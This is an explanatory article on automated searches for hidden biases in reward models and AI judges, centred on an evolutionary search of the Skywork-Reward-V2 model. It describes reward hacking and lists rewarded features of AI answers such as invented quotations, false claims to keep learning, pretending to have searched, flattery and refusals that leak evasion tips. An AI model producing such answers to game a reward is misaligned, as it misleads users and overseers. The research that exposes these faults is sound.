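# Biases in reward models and AI judges found by automated search

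## What counts as a bias, and how a search for unknown ones works

Reward models and AI judges are programs that grade the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers use them because people are slow and expensive graders, and training and testing a chatbot both require many grades. A bias is a consistent preference for a feature that does not make an answer better, or makes it worse. The long-known examples are preferences for length and flattery, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found both in a set of five high-quality reward models. Since 2025, several groups have built automated searches for biases that nobody had listed beforehand. Some of the biases they found are odd, such as higher scores for answers with extra spaces between words.

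### Two kinds of scorer

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually make one, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into the reward. They then train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the better answer. In the next stage, the reward model's scores replace those people's judgments, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers that get higher rewards. If a useless feature raises the reward, training can push the chatbot towards that too, a problem known as reward hacking.

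The training rests on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the rewards of two answers r₁ and r₂. The probability of preferring answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward would change no preference, and a reward of 7 means nothing without another to compare it with. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule assigns to the human choice. If the answer people chose leads by 2, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the penalty is about 2.13. This procedure gives the model no information about why people preferred an answer. A feature that tends to accompany good answers in the training pairs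 can therefore earn reward by itself.

An AI judge needs no such training. It is a general language model that receives written instructions, a prompt and two answers, and returns a verdict (some judges grade one answer at a time instead). Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions, which asks for a short explanation and then a choice of A, B or a tie. The instructions also try to prevent the biases their writers knew about by telling the judge to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants.

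AI judges now decide the results of chatbot comparisons such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and many developers use them instead of reward models to create training preferences. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists two more uses, building benchmarks and selecting training data. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), language models now routinely replace human raters, although earlier audits had shown that an answer's position, its style and whether the judge wrote it all affect the verdict.

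### Measuring a preference for one feature

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines an attribute as a feature of an answer described in plain language, such as "ends with a question", together with a yes-or-no test of whether a given text has it.

A preference for ending with a question is hard to measure by collecting many answers and comparing the average reward of those that end with a question with the average of the rest. Answers with the attribute may be so rare that their average reward is hard to estimate, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give for not using this method. They may also differ from the other answers in other ways, such as length or friendliness, and the comparison would mix the effects of all these differences.

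So the researchers manufacture the comparison. A rewriter, which is another language model, edits an answer so that it gains or loses the attribute while everything else stays as close as possible to the original. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Over n such pairs, the bias strength of a reward model for attribute A is the average difference in reward:

R(A) = (1/n) × Σ [reward with A − reward without A]

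A judge that only picks winners has no rewards to subtract, so its figure is a judge win rate:

J(A) = (1/n) × Σ j, where j is 1 if the judge prefers the version with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise

Here is a made-up case. Suppose the attribute is "opens with a proverb", and a rewriter has produced four pairs.

| Pair | Reward with proverb | Reward without | Difference | Judge prefers | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
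| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | without | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | without | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | +1.0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 | with | 1 |

The differences add up to 2.4, so the bias strength is 0.6. The judge's column adds up to 1.5, for a win rate of 0.375. Wang and colleagues call an attribute a bias of the reward model when R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, and the proverb meets both conditions. (Four pairs prove nothing, of course. If the judge had gone the other way on pair 1, the win rate would have been 0.625.)

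The second condition requires a value judgement. A reward model should score accurate answers higher, so a positive bias strength for accuracy is not a fault. The searches differ in how they decide which preferences are bad. Wang and colleagues use a reference judge, a strong AI judge (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5) that stands in for human opinion. Lai and colleagues use questions with objectively correct answers and measure the error rate, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the answer known to be worse. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compare judges' choices with those people made on the same pairs. These standards can disagree. If people like a feature for bad reasons, such as confidently stated fabrications, a comparison with human choices would not reveal a judge's preference for it, but a check against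 correct answers might.

### Naming the suspects in advance

Before the automated searches, investigators usually decided in advance which features to test. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) fixed a list of 15 attributes before testing began, including appropriateness, assertiveness, sensitivity and verbosity, and gave each a one-line definition. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate possible explanations for differences in score, then grouped these and filled the gaps from earlier work.

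For each pair of answers, GPT-4o rewrote the one with the higher reward to make it worse on a given attribute, and the one with the lower reward to make it better. To keep the edits small, it first picked out the words relevant to that attribute and focused its changes on them. Jiang and colleagues measured the preference flip rate, which is how often a rewrite reversed the reward model's preference. They compared three small reward models on three sets of human preferences. On the set about harmful requests, one model reacted most to rewrites that touched on harm, evasion, sensitive information and neutrality. It was also the only one of the three trained on that set, which suggests that the method detects real sensitivities in the models.

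But a flip rate measures sensitivity, which is often desirable. For example, a reward model should reverse its preference when the answer it preferred becomes dangerous.

Jiang and colleagues found the most striking fault in the models by reading the rewrites. When asked to make an answer less appropriate, GPT-4o had often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?" In 110 such pairs, the three small models preferred the rude version 75%, 51% and 56% of the time. Two stronger models, each with 8 billion parameters, preferred it 30% and 15% of the time. Swearing was not on the list of attributes, so someone had to notice it among the rewrites for a broader one, appropriateness. This supports the criticism in *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that attributes fixed in advance can be too coarse to capture specific scoring behaviour and cannot reveal a preference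 outside the list.

### Letting the search do the naming

Most of the newer searches share four steps: propose, rewrite, score and filter.

A language model proposes candidate biases from evidence of how the scorer behaves. Wang and colleagues show it several answers to one prompt with their rewards, and ask which features go with the better-rewarded answers. They deliberately don't mention reward model biases, because the well-known ones are in the language model's training data and it might repeat them. Lai and colleagues give a stronger model cases that the judge got wrong, including the judge's explanations of its choices, and ask it to name the bias. These proposals are guesses, and many are bad. Fewer than half of the proposed reasons held up even from a model that He and colleagues trained specifically to say why one answer outscored another. They tested each reason in both directions,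 adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one.

The rewriting step, which produces the counterfactual pairs, is probably the weakest part of the method, because rewriters also make changes nobody asked for. A model told to make an answer more cheerful may also tidy its grammar, and the reward may rise because of the grammar. To correct for this, *RATE* (2024) rewrites the answer a second time to undo the requested change, then compares the once-rewritten version with the twice-rewritten one. Both versions carry the rewriter's habits, so the effects of those habits should roughly cancel. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits that keep length and tone the same. For their final checks, they use rewriters from three companies, reasoning that three models are less likely to share one bad habit.

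Scoring either repeats the arithmetic of the proverb example on a larger scale or compares error rates before and after the rewrite. Filtering then keeps only the candidates that the scorer favours and that are undesirable by the chosen standard. Some searches use these candidates to start another round. Wang and colleagues ask a language model for variations on them, while Lai and colleagues add them to the biases that they inject into answers in the next round, to try to provoke new mistakes.

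Wedgwood and colleagues depart from this outline by skipping the rewriter and using existing pairs of answers. They identify how the paired answers differ with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a few active features that people can often interpret. They then use a regression to estimate how strongly each difference predicts the judge's choice. This avoids the rewriter's side effects, but it brings back the problem that features of natural answers tend to occur together, and the regression can hold constant only the features it includes.

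### How new is "unanticipated"?

Some unknown biases are features that no investigator would have thought to write down, such as the extra spaces. Others are specific forms of a familiar fault. Researchers already knew that reward models can favour invented content, but the search by Wang and colleagues found a narrower candidate, a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official.

At the other end is a familiar feature in an unfamiliar setting. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture it favoured only bold type. On 64 prompts that asked for a how-to guide to an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists. Formatting had been on everyone's list for years, yet an average over all kinds of prompt would have missed this preference. (Whether it is a *bias* is another matter, since a list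 may well be the right form for a set of instructions.)

A count of "new biases" can mix all of these, so a higher count doesn't always mean a search has found more: forty variations on wordiness are a smaller finding than four unrelated faults.

### False positives among hundreds of candidates

A search that proposes its own features can try a great many of them, and this creates a statistical problem that a list of 15 has in a much milder form. Rewards vary from pair to pair for all sorts of reasons, so an attribute with no real effect will sometimes show a positive average by luck. The usual guard is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no effect. Investigators conventionally accept a finding when it falls below 0.05. (For the four proverb pairs, a standard one-sided t-test on the rewards gives about 0.13.)

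One run of the search by Wang and colleagues tests 320 attributes. If none of them affected the reward, about 16 would still pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. Requiring that the reference judge dislike the attribute removes fewer of these false positives than one might expect. Many odd insertions do make an answer worse, so the judge would dislike them, and they would be counted as biases if they passed the reward test by chance.

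The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. With 320 tests, a finding would need an uncorrected p-value below about 0.00016 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If each of m tests has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false alarm, the chance of any false alarm is at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. The stricter threshold also excludes real but weak effects.

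Testing on held-out data allows a less strict correction. The top candidates out of hundreds score well partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to prompts that weren't used to select them. Wang and colleagues therefore test only the candidates that survive the last round, ten in their main runs, on a new set of validation prompts. They then need to correct for ten tests instead of 320, because the discarded candidates were never tested on those prompts. After a manual check, 17 candidates went on to another unseen test set, and 10 of them passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven may still be real biases, since the final test used a stricter threshold of 0.01 and required at least two of the three rewriters to support the effect.

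Other searches use less strict tests or apply strict tests to a different question. Wedgwood and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction when testing whether a feature's description is accurate, with 100 held-out pairs for each feature, and 18 of the 32 features from their most interpretable method passed. Lai and colleagues use a separate test dataset, but they keep any candidate that raises the judge's error rate at all, so a candidate with no effect could pass nearly half the time.

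Neither safeguard protects against a rewriter that makes the same unwanted change in every pair. The effect of that change is real, so it will show up again on fresh prompts and be mistaken for the effect of the intended change.

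## An evolutionary search of a leading open reward model

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable reward model with 8 billion parameters that Skywork AI released in July 2025. It was a demanding choice because its makers had tried hard to avoid such faults. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) blame the weakness of earlier open reward models mainly on poor preference data. They gathered 40 million pairs of answers and kept 26 million for training. The first stage produced about a million pairs. People verified some of the labels, and language models supplied the rest, guided by human-verified examples. In the second stage, language models and earlier reward models sorted the remaining pairs without human help. The team then trained the model using only the Bradley–Terry rule.

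The resulting model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, compared with 82.1 for the best outside model in the comparison. Another test, RM-Bench, checks whether a reward model scores answers on their substance rather than an attractive style. In its hardest condition, the new model picked the right answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 54% for a rival with 70 billion parameters. But tests like RM-Bench cover only the styles their designers thought of.

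Wang and colleagues published the search in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract names only one reward model, so the findings are based on that one.

### From 20 topics to ten finalists

Wang and colleagues first wrote one-line descriptions by hand of 20 kinds of request, such as debugging Python, interpreting a dream, drafting a workplace email, and asking for affirmation of a conspiracy theory. A language model then wrote chatty, specific prompts for each kind. One user asks whether it is ethical to end a relationship by text with somebody who tends to yell, and another is sure that the moon rocks are props. The search is run separately for each topic, because a feature that raises rewards for answers about politics may not raise them for emails.

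Six models from Meta, Mistral, Google and Alibaba generated the answers. Five of them have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing the ranked answers to a language model, so that the best-rewarded answer appears to be the worst. They then ask the model to propose features that are more common among the answers that appear to score low. The reversal leads it to look for flaws that the reward model may be rewarding, whereas with the true order it might list virtues such as clarity.

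After merging near-duplicates, the search has 64 candidate attributes and runs for five rounds. In the first round, the rewriter, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, adds each attribute to answers to 16 prompts. The reward model scores each edited answer and the original, and the search drops up to 40% of the candidates, starting with the lowest bias strengths. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the pairs for the remaining candidates, and the search drops up to 30% of those, starting with the highest judge win rates. Filtering with the reward model first reduces the number of calls to the judge, which are the main expense.

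The search then selects 16 survivors using two measures. The ideal candidate has a high bias strength and a low judge win rate, but many do well on only one. Wang and colleagues use the Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.

Three candidates from the topic of AI consciousness illustrate this, with figures from GPT-5-mini's rewrites in the final test. Using the vocabulary of cognitive psychology had a bias strength of 2.22 and a judge win rate of 0.21. Adding short explanations in brackets had 2.16 and 0.36, which is worse on both measures, so it is off the frontier. Claiming to "continuously learn" had a bias strength of only 0.84, but its win rate of 0.12 was the lowest of the three. Neither of the others beats it on both measures, so it stays on the frontier.

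The search first takes the candidates on the frontier, then those on the frontier of what is left, and so on until it fills 16 places. If the last group has more candidates than places left, it takes those with the highest bias strength. This avoids having to decide how many points of reward a drop in win rate is worth.

A language model then mutates each surviving attribute by writing four variations on it, based on the attribute, its history in the search and the other survivors. The search tests the 64 new attributes against the 16 old ones on 32 newly drawn prompts, and the cycle repeats. By the end, the search has tested 320 attributes and kept ten. It uses only the reward model's scores, not its internals, so anyone who can run a reward model could search it in the same way.

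### The 17 candidates

Each of the 20 topics had ten finalists, so up to 200 candidates could reach the validation prompts. The 17 that passed validation and the manual check came from only seven topics. In addition to GPT-5-mini, the final test also used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters, and each model produced about 250 pairs per candidate.

To check that at least two of the three rewriters support an effect, Wang and colleagues take the middle of the three p-values, double it, multiply by 17 for the number of candidates, and require the result to be below 0.01. The largest p-value doesn't affect the result, so a candidate can pass even if one rewriter's edits have no effect or the opposite effect.

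The table gives the bias strength for each rewriter, followed by the three judge win rates in the same order. The 95% margins on the bias strengths range from ±0.10 to ±0.90.

| | Topic | Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku | Grok | Judge win rates | Significant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Python debugging | "Notes:" part in each docstring, with assumptions and edge cases | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.26 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.35 | neither |
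| B2 | Python debugging | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | reward only |
| B3 | Made-up events | Pretends to have run a search and reports findings | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 | 0.56, 0.46, 0.34 | neither |
| B4 | Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | both |
| B5 | AI consciousness | Short explanations of terms in brackets | +2.16 | +1.47 | +1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 | both |
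| B6 | AI consciousness | Claims to "continuously learn" | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 | both |
| B7 | AI consciousness | Cognitive psychology vocabulary | +2.22 | +0.42 | +0.24 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.23 | judge only |
| B8 | Politics | Opens with a claim to be an objective, unbiased AI | +1.16 | +1.33 | +1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 | both |
| B9 | Politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | both |
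| B10 | Politics | A "What would change my view" sentence | +3.08 | +1.99 | +1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | reward only |
| B11 | Conspiracy theories | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.24 | +1.05 | +0.39 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.09 | both |
| B12 | Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | both |
| B13 | Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence to investigate further | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | both |
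| B14 | Unethical requests | Short checklist for reporting the behaviour | +2.07 | +1.77 | +0.58 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.16 | both |
| B15 | Unethical requests | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | both |
| B16 | TikTok ideas | A silent or natural-sound version of each idea | +3.06 | +2.01 | +0.01 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.44 | reward only |
| B17 | TikTok ideas | Long bullets or paragraphs instead of punchy lines | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | judge only |

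Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge, including the triple spaces and the unsourced quotation. Three passed only for the reward model, two only for the judge and two for neither.

"Hope this helps!" failed even though it had the most consistent effect on the reward in the table, raising it by about 0.9 with all three rewriters. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.9 means the reward model prefers the answer with the phrase about 71% of the time. The judge showed no preference, with a win rate of exactly 0.50 each time. The phrase therefore doesn't meet Wang and colleagues' definition of a bias, since a polite sign-off is useless but not harmful. Yet most people would call a preference for something that adds nothing a bias, and this one appears in answers about Python code, where a reader mostly wants the code to work.

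The opening disclaimer about politics, "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", raised the reward by between 1.16 and 1.33. The judge had only a mild preference against it and still chose the response containing it in about two pairs out of five. A biased chatbot can produce the same disclaimer, so if the reward model favours the claim whatever follows it, training can teach a chatbot to call itself objective without making it more objective.

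The explanations in brackets had a larger effect, from 1.47 to 2.16. In one example, the user had asked for a short answer about whether the chatbot had subjective experience. The rewriter added three of these explanations, one of which defined self-awareness as "subjective experience", a phrase the user had already used. Other insertions would be more useful to some readers, such as a note in an answer about hearing audio that a waveform is amplitude over time. The judge's win rates of 0.26 to 0.39 are consistent with this mix of more and less useful explanations.

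The claim to "continuously learn" is a clearer fault, because it is false. Chatbots of this kind do not learn from a conversation after it ends, as one of the sampled answers explained before a rewriter edited it. The judge preferred the version with the claim in only 11% or 12% of pairs. The effect on the reward is modest, between 0.57 and 0.95, but about a tenth of the sampled answers on this topic already made such a claim. Training can only reinforce what a chatbot sometimes produces, so a preference for a false claim that small models already make is more worrying than a stronger preference for something they would almost never write. For this reason, Wang and colleagues caution that a chatbot may never learn some of the biases on their list.

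Among the conspiracy theory candidates, praise for the user's vigilance is a form of flattery. An ordinary flattery test might miss it, because the answer can decline to endorse the theory while complimenting the user on having doubts.

A more serious problem appears among the candidates about unethical requests, where some refusals reveal part of what the user asked for. One user asked how to get into a sold-out concert without a ticket. The original answer simply refused. The rewrite also refused, but then explained that people get caught because they look nervous or carry mismatched identification. The reward model gave these refusals higher scores on average with both GPT-5-mini's and Claude Haiku's edits.

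### Different rewriters, different effects

GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter used during the search, and in the final test it produced the largest bias strength for 12 of the 17 candidates. Claude Haiku produced the largest for the other five, and Grok for none. If the three rewriters were equally likely to produce the largest bias strength for each candidate, GPT-5-mini would do so for 12 or more candidates about once in 500 tests. The average bias strengths across all 17 candidates were 2.03 for GPT-5-mini, 1.31 for Claude Haiku and 0.80 for Grok.

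The likely reason is that candidates reached the final by raising the reward when GPT-5-mini wrote the edits. Anything peculiar to that model's edits that raised the reward therefore helped them through, and testing on fresh prompts doesn't correct for that. This makes the average for the other two rewriters a better guide to the size of an effect than the GPT-5-mini figure.

In the most extreme case, long bullets in answers about TikTok ideas, the bias strength was 6.37 when GPT-5-mini rewrote the answers, 0.27 with Claude Haiku and 0.99 with Grok. The 95% margin for Claude Haiku is ±0.70, so its edits may have had no effect. A separate check found long bullets in only 77.3% of the rewritten answers and in 29.7% of the originals. For every other candidate, at least 91% of the rewrites had the intended attribute. The instructions also conflict, since the rewriter must make the bullets long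 but keep the answer at roughly the same length. If GPT-5-mini made the answers longer, much of the 6.37 could come from the familiar preference for length.

The psychology vocabulary dropped in the same way, from 2.22 to 0.42 and 0.24. It had pushed the bracketed explanations off the frontier in the example above, but of the two, only the bracketed explanations passed the final test. So selection with a single rewriter can favour the less reliable of two candidates.

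The rewriters may disagree partly because they interpret some attributes differently, and not only because of unwanted edits. They agree closely when the attribute specifies the exact text, as with "Hope this helps!" and the political disclaimer, where the largest and smallest effects differ by 0.08 and 0.17, respectively. They disagree most when the description is less specific. An instruction to use psychology vocabulary, for example, could produce two technical words or a paragraph of them, so each rewriter may be following it faithfully but testing a slightly different attribute.

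Two of the ten that passed look weaker when the reward and the judge's verdict have to come from the same edits. Take the encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory:

- With GPT-5-mini's edits, the reward rose by 1.73 and the judge's win rate was 0.32, so both conditions for a bias held.
- With Claude Haiku's, the reward rose by 2.08, but the judge slightly preferred the edited answers, at 0.55.
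- With Grok's, the judge strongly disliked the edited answers, at 0.11, but the reward fell by 0.17.

The candidate passed the reward test because of GPT-5-mini's and Claude Haiku's edits, and the judge test because of GPT-5-mini's and Grok's, so only GPT-5-mini produced text that the reward model favoured and the judge ranked lower. The same happened with the mistakes that get people caught, where the judge preferred Claude Haiku's edits 57% of the time. A stricter test would count only the rewriters whose edits met both conditions. The checklist for reporting bad behaviour would then have two rewriters in its favour, because Grok's effect of 0.58 is smaller than its margin of ±0.76. The other seven candidates would have all three: the unsourced quotation, the bracketed explanations, the claim to keep learning, the disclaimer, the triple spaces, the praise for vigilance and the mental health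 suggestion.

The judge's win rates also varied by rewriter. Claude Haiku's edits had the highest win rate on 11 of the 17 candidates. Their win rate averaged 0.36, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5-mini's and 0.24 for Grok's. The judge may prefer Claude Haiku's writing because both models come from Anthropic, or Claude Haiku may insert odd material more smoothly than the other rewriters do.

Comparing an edited answer with an untouched original can also mislead, because the edit may change more than the intended feature. *RATE* shows this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The experiment added typing errors only to reviews that did. When GPT-4o rewrote those reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the rewards rose. Comparing originals with single rewrites therefore wrongly showed a penalty for initial vowels. The penalty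 grew as the reviews contained more errors, while the double-rewrite method's estimate stayed close to the correct answer of zero.

Wang and colleagues use single rewrites, and they always add the attribute and never remove it, so their results are open to the same error. They do tell the rewriters to leave mistakes alone, and there are signs that this mostly worked. Grok's edits had almost no effect for several candidates, which would be unlikely if every answer gained a large bonus just from passing through Grok. GPT-5-mini also graded a sample of about 490 pairs from each rewriter for unnecessary changes, and at least 95% of each sample got a 9 or a 10 out of 10. (It was grading its own work in one of the three samples, though the scores for the other two were almost as high.)

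On individual answers, the reward differences produced by any two rewriters correlated only moderately (0.51 to 0.53), so one rewriter's results account for just over a quarter of the variation in another's. Averages over 250 pairs are much steadier, but a single counterfactual pair is weak evidence of what the reward model prefers.

### Adding a sentence to "I can't help with that"

Wang and colleagues print 15 example pairs, three for each of five randomly chosen attributes, and invite readers to confirm that the rewritten answers are worse. A different problem is that for three of the attributes (the unsourced quotation, the mistakes that get people caught, and the mental health suggestion), eight of the nine original answers are refusals of one or two sentences, including one that says only "I can't help with that."

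Adding a suggestion to a five-word answer inevitably makes it longer, in that example 18 words. The suggestion was also the answer's only content, since the original gave the user no information. The reward might have risen because of the mental health suggestion, because of the extra length, or because the reward model prefers almost any reply to a bare refusal. Adding an unrelated, harmless sentence of the same length to the same refusals would help separate these explanations. If that raised the reward just as much, the finding would be about short refusals rather than mental health suggestions.

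The problem affects the bracketed explanations and the triple spaces less than other candidates. Their examples start from answers several sentences long, and changing the spaces adds no words. The claim to "continuously learn" and the political disclaimer fall in between. Each adds a sentence or a clause, which matters less in a longer answer.

The short refusals also change the question the judge answers. When a user wants to know how to get past a ticket taker, a plain refusal is a reasonable reply, and adding tips makes it worse. When a user asks whether a video game update quietly let console and PC players play together, "I can't verify" is a poor answer, and the rewriter made it worse by inventing a statement from the game's developer. The judge prefers the original in both cases, but a chatbot that learned to give replies like these would not be very useful.

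### Is it wrong to suggest a mental health professional?

The mental health suggestion (B12) has the largest effect of the ten that passed, between 2.46 and 3.20, and the result holds for all three rewriters. It is one of the strongest findings statistically, but it is less clear that the effect is a flaw in the reward model.

The suggestion to see a professional is easy to fault in these examples. One user asks whether contrails are a cover story, another whether a shadow government stole an election, and a third whether the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive and hiding in Cuba. None of them mentions distress. The suggestion implies that their opinion is a symptom, which is condescending and unlikely to persuade anyone, and it doesn't answer their question. The judge preferred the answer without the suggestion roughly four times out of five.

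On the other hand, the suggestion applies only if the topic is causing distress, and some people who believe that powerful groups are plotting against them are frightened. A user who is not distressed can easily ignore it. In two of the three examples, the rest of the answer was a refusal, so the suggestion was the only part that might have helped anybody.

Whether the feature makes an answer worse depends on the user and the rest of the answer, and a judge win rate averages over these differences. The verdict also comes from one AI judge, though the investigators' own manual check supported it. Wang and colleagues note that their method works for any two models and finds features that one rates higher and the other rates lower, even if neither model is better. B12 is more safely described as a difference in how Skywork's model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate tone. The evidence of a fault would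 be stronger if the suggestion raised the reward as much for a question about Tupac as for a message from someone who was plainly afraid.

The same caution applies less strongly to the bracketed explanations. It hardly applies to the false claim about learning or the invented quotation, because those are faults however the judge rates them.

### What the search could have missed

Wang and colleagues tested whether their method overlooks biases by planting some and checking whether the proposing model named them. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headings, and using lists. The same reward model served as both scorer and judge. Whenever a feature was present, they added a fixed amount to the scorer's reward and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also added random noise to both rewards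 to imitate the effects of everything else in an answer.

In the opening-word test, the planted bias stayed constant while the noise increased. The proposing model continued to name the feature even when the noise was much larger than the bias. This could mean that the search tolerates noise, or that the model lists conspicuous features of the text without learning much from the scores. Opening with "Certainly" is a well-known chatbot habit, so it would be easy to guess. Trials with no planted bias would show how often the model names it anyway.

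How common the feature was in the sampled answers mattered more. The proposing model did best when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it, and worse when nearly all or nearly none had it. This makes sense, since a comparison needs examples of both. These measurements are rough because each point comes from only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten, for instance, are compatible with a true success rate between 49% and 94%.

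The test covers only the proposal step, so it can't show whether a correctly named bias would survive the later rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias, but acknowledge that they probably didn't find every bias, since 13 of the 20 topics produced nothing. For example, the search identified triple spaces only in answers about politics, but in follow-up tests they also raised rewards on several other topics, including three where the measured effect was larger.

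Mutation may help find rare features. Five of the 17 candidates, including "Hope this helps!" and the triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues checked, so a model that only compared existing answers would have had little chance of noticing them. Mutation may have produced them by varying something more common, such as a friendly ending or unusual formatting.

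### Deep search against flat search

If mutation and selection are worth the trouble, five rounds should find more than one big round with the same number of candidates. Wang and colleagues compared three designs, each testing 320 attributes:

- five rounds, with four variations on each survivor
- three rounds, with eight variations on each survivor
- one round, in which a language model wrote four variations on each of 64 starting attributes before any testing

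The candidates that passed validation were compared on bias strength, judge win rate, and a combined score that penalises attributes that are similar in meaning. The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the flat search.

Wang and colleagues ran each design only once, because of the cost, and only 6 of the 20 topics produced any candidates that passed. The language models that propose and vary the attributes behave differently from run to run, so repeating the five-round search could produce a noticeably different list. The trend was roughly consistent across topics, but they say that rigorous conclusions would need more independent runs. In the ICML abstract, they report evidence that evolutionary iteration outperforms flat search, while in the version listed at ICLR, another machine learning conference, they say only that iteration "provides benefits".

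Even if the advantage is real, it may come from retesting rather than mutation. The five-round search retests early candidates on new prompts in every round, so those that did well by luck are likely to drop out. The flat search tests each of its 320 candidates once, on 32 prompts, and keeps the best ten, so more of its finalists will have done well by luck and more will fail validation. A search that retested the surviving candidates in every round without mutating them would show how much of the advantage comes from retesting alone.

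## Extra spaces and invented details: two findings followed up

Wang and colleagues ran further tests on two of their ten confirmed biases, the triple spaces between words and the unsourced quotation from a named official. The tests showed that both descriptions were misleading. The effect of the spaces varies so much by topic that it often reverses, and the preference for the quotation appears to be part of a wider preference for invented details.

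### From one typo to triple spaces

The line that led to triple spaces began by accident. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the proposing model suggested typos as a candidate. The guess was wrong, but the search kept mutating it:

| Step | Attribute | Bias strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typos | −0.40 |
| 2 | Doubled words | −0.76 |
| 3 | Extra spacing | +0.91 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 |

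A search that kept only the candidates with the highest rewards would have dropped this line at the start. It probably survived because the reference judge penalizes careless errors so heavily, and a very low judge win rate can keep a candidate in the search despite a poor effect on the reward. That gave the search time to turn a bad idea into a better one. Luck also played a large part, since a run with no typo among its sampled answers might never have produced this finding.

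The four figures are rough, because each comes from at most 32 prompts. If rewards varied from pair to pair as much as they did in the final test, the 95% margin on 32 pairs would be around ±0.9. Typos may therefore have had no effect, and the fall from +0.91 to +0.41 doesn't mean that triple spaces work less well than extra spacing in general.

The final test used many more pairs and gives much stronger evidence. Triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 with every rewriter, but the judge preferred them in only 2% of pairs.

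An unwanted edit is unlikely to explain this result, because the three rewriters agreed closely. Wang and colleagues compared the rewriters' full distributions of reward differences as well as their averages. For any cut-off, the share of pairs with a reward difference below it differs by less than 4 percentage points between any two rewriters. For the claim to "continuously learn", the largest such gap is 16 points.

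### The same spaces on 20 topics

Wang and colleagues then added triple spaces to answers on all 20 of their topics:

| Topic | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| AI consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Odd but harmless requests | +1.43 ± 0.31 |
| Politics | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Moral dilemmas | +1.30 ± 0.37 |
| TikTok ideas | +1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
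| Creative writing | +0.82 ± 0.29 |
| Unethical requests | +0.59 ± 0.24 |
| Made-up events | +0.53 ± 0.22 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.41 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Emotional support | +0.20 ± 0.45 |
| Dream interpretation | −0.67 ± 0.37 |
| Critique of the user's writing | −0.97 ± 0.27 |
| Simple web pages | −1.21 ± 0.22 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
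| Science explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

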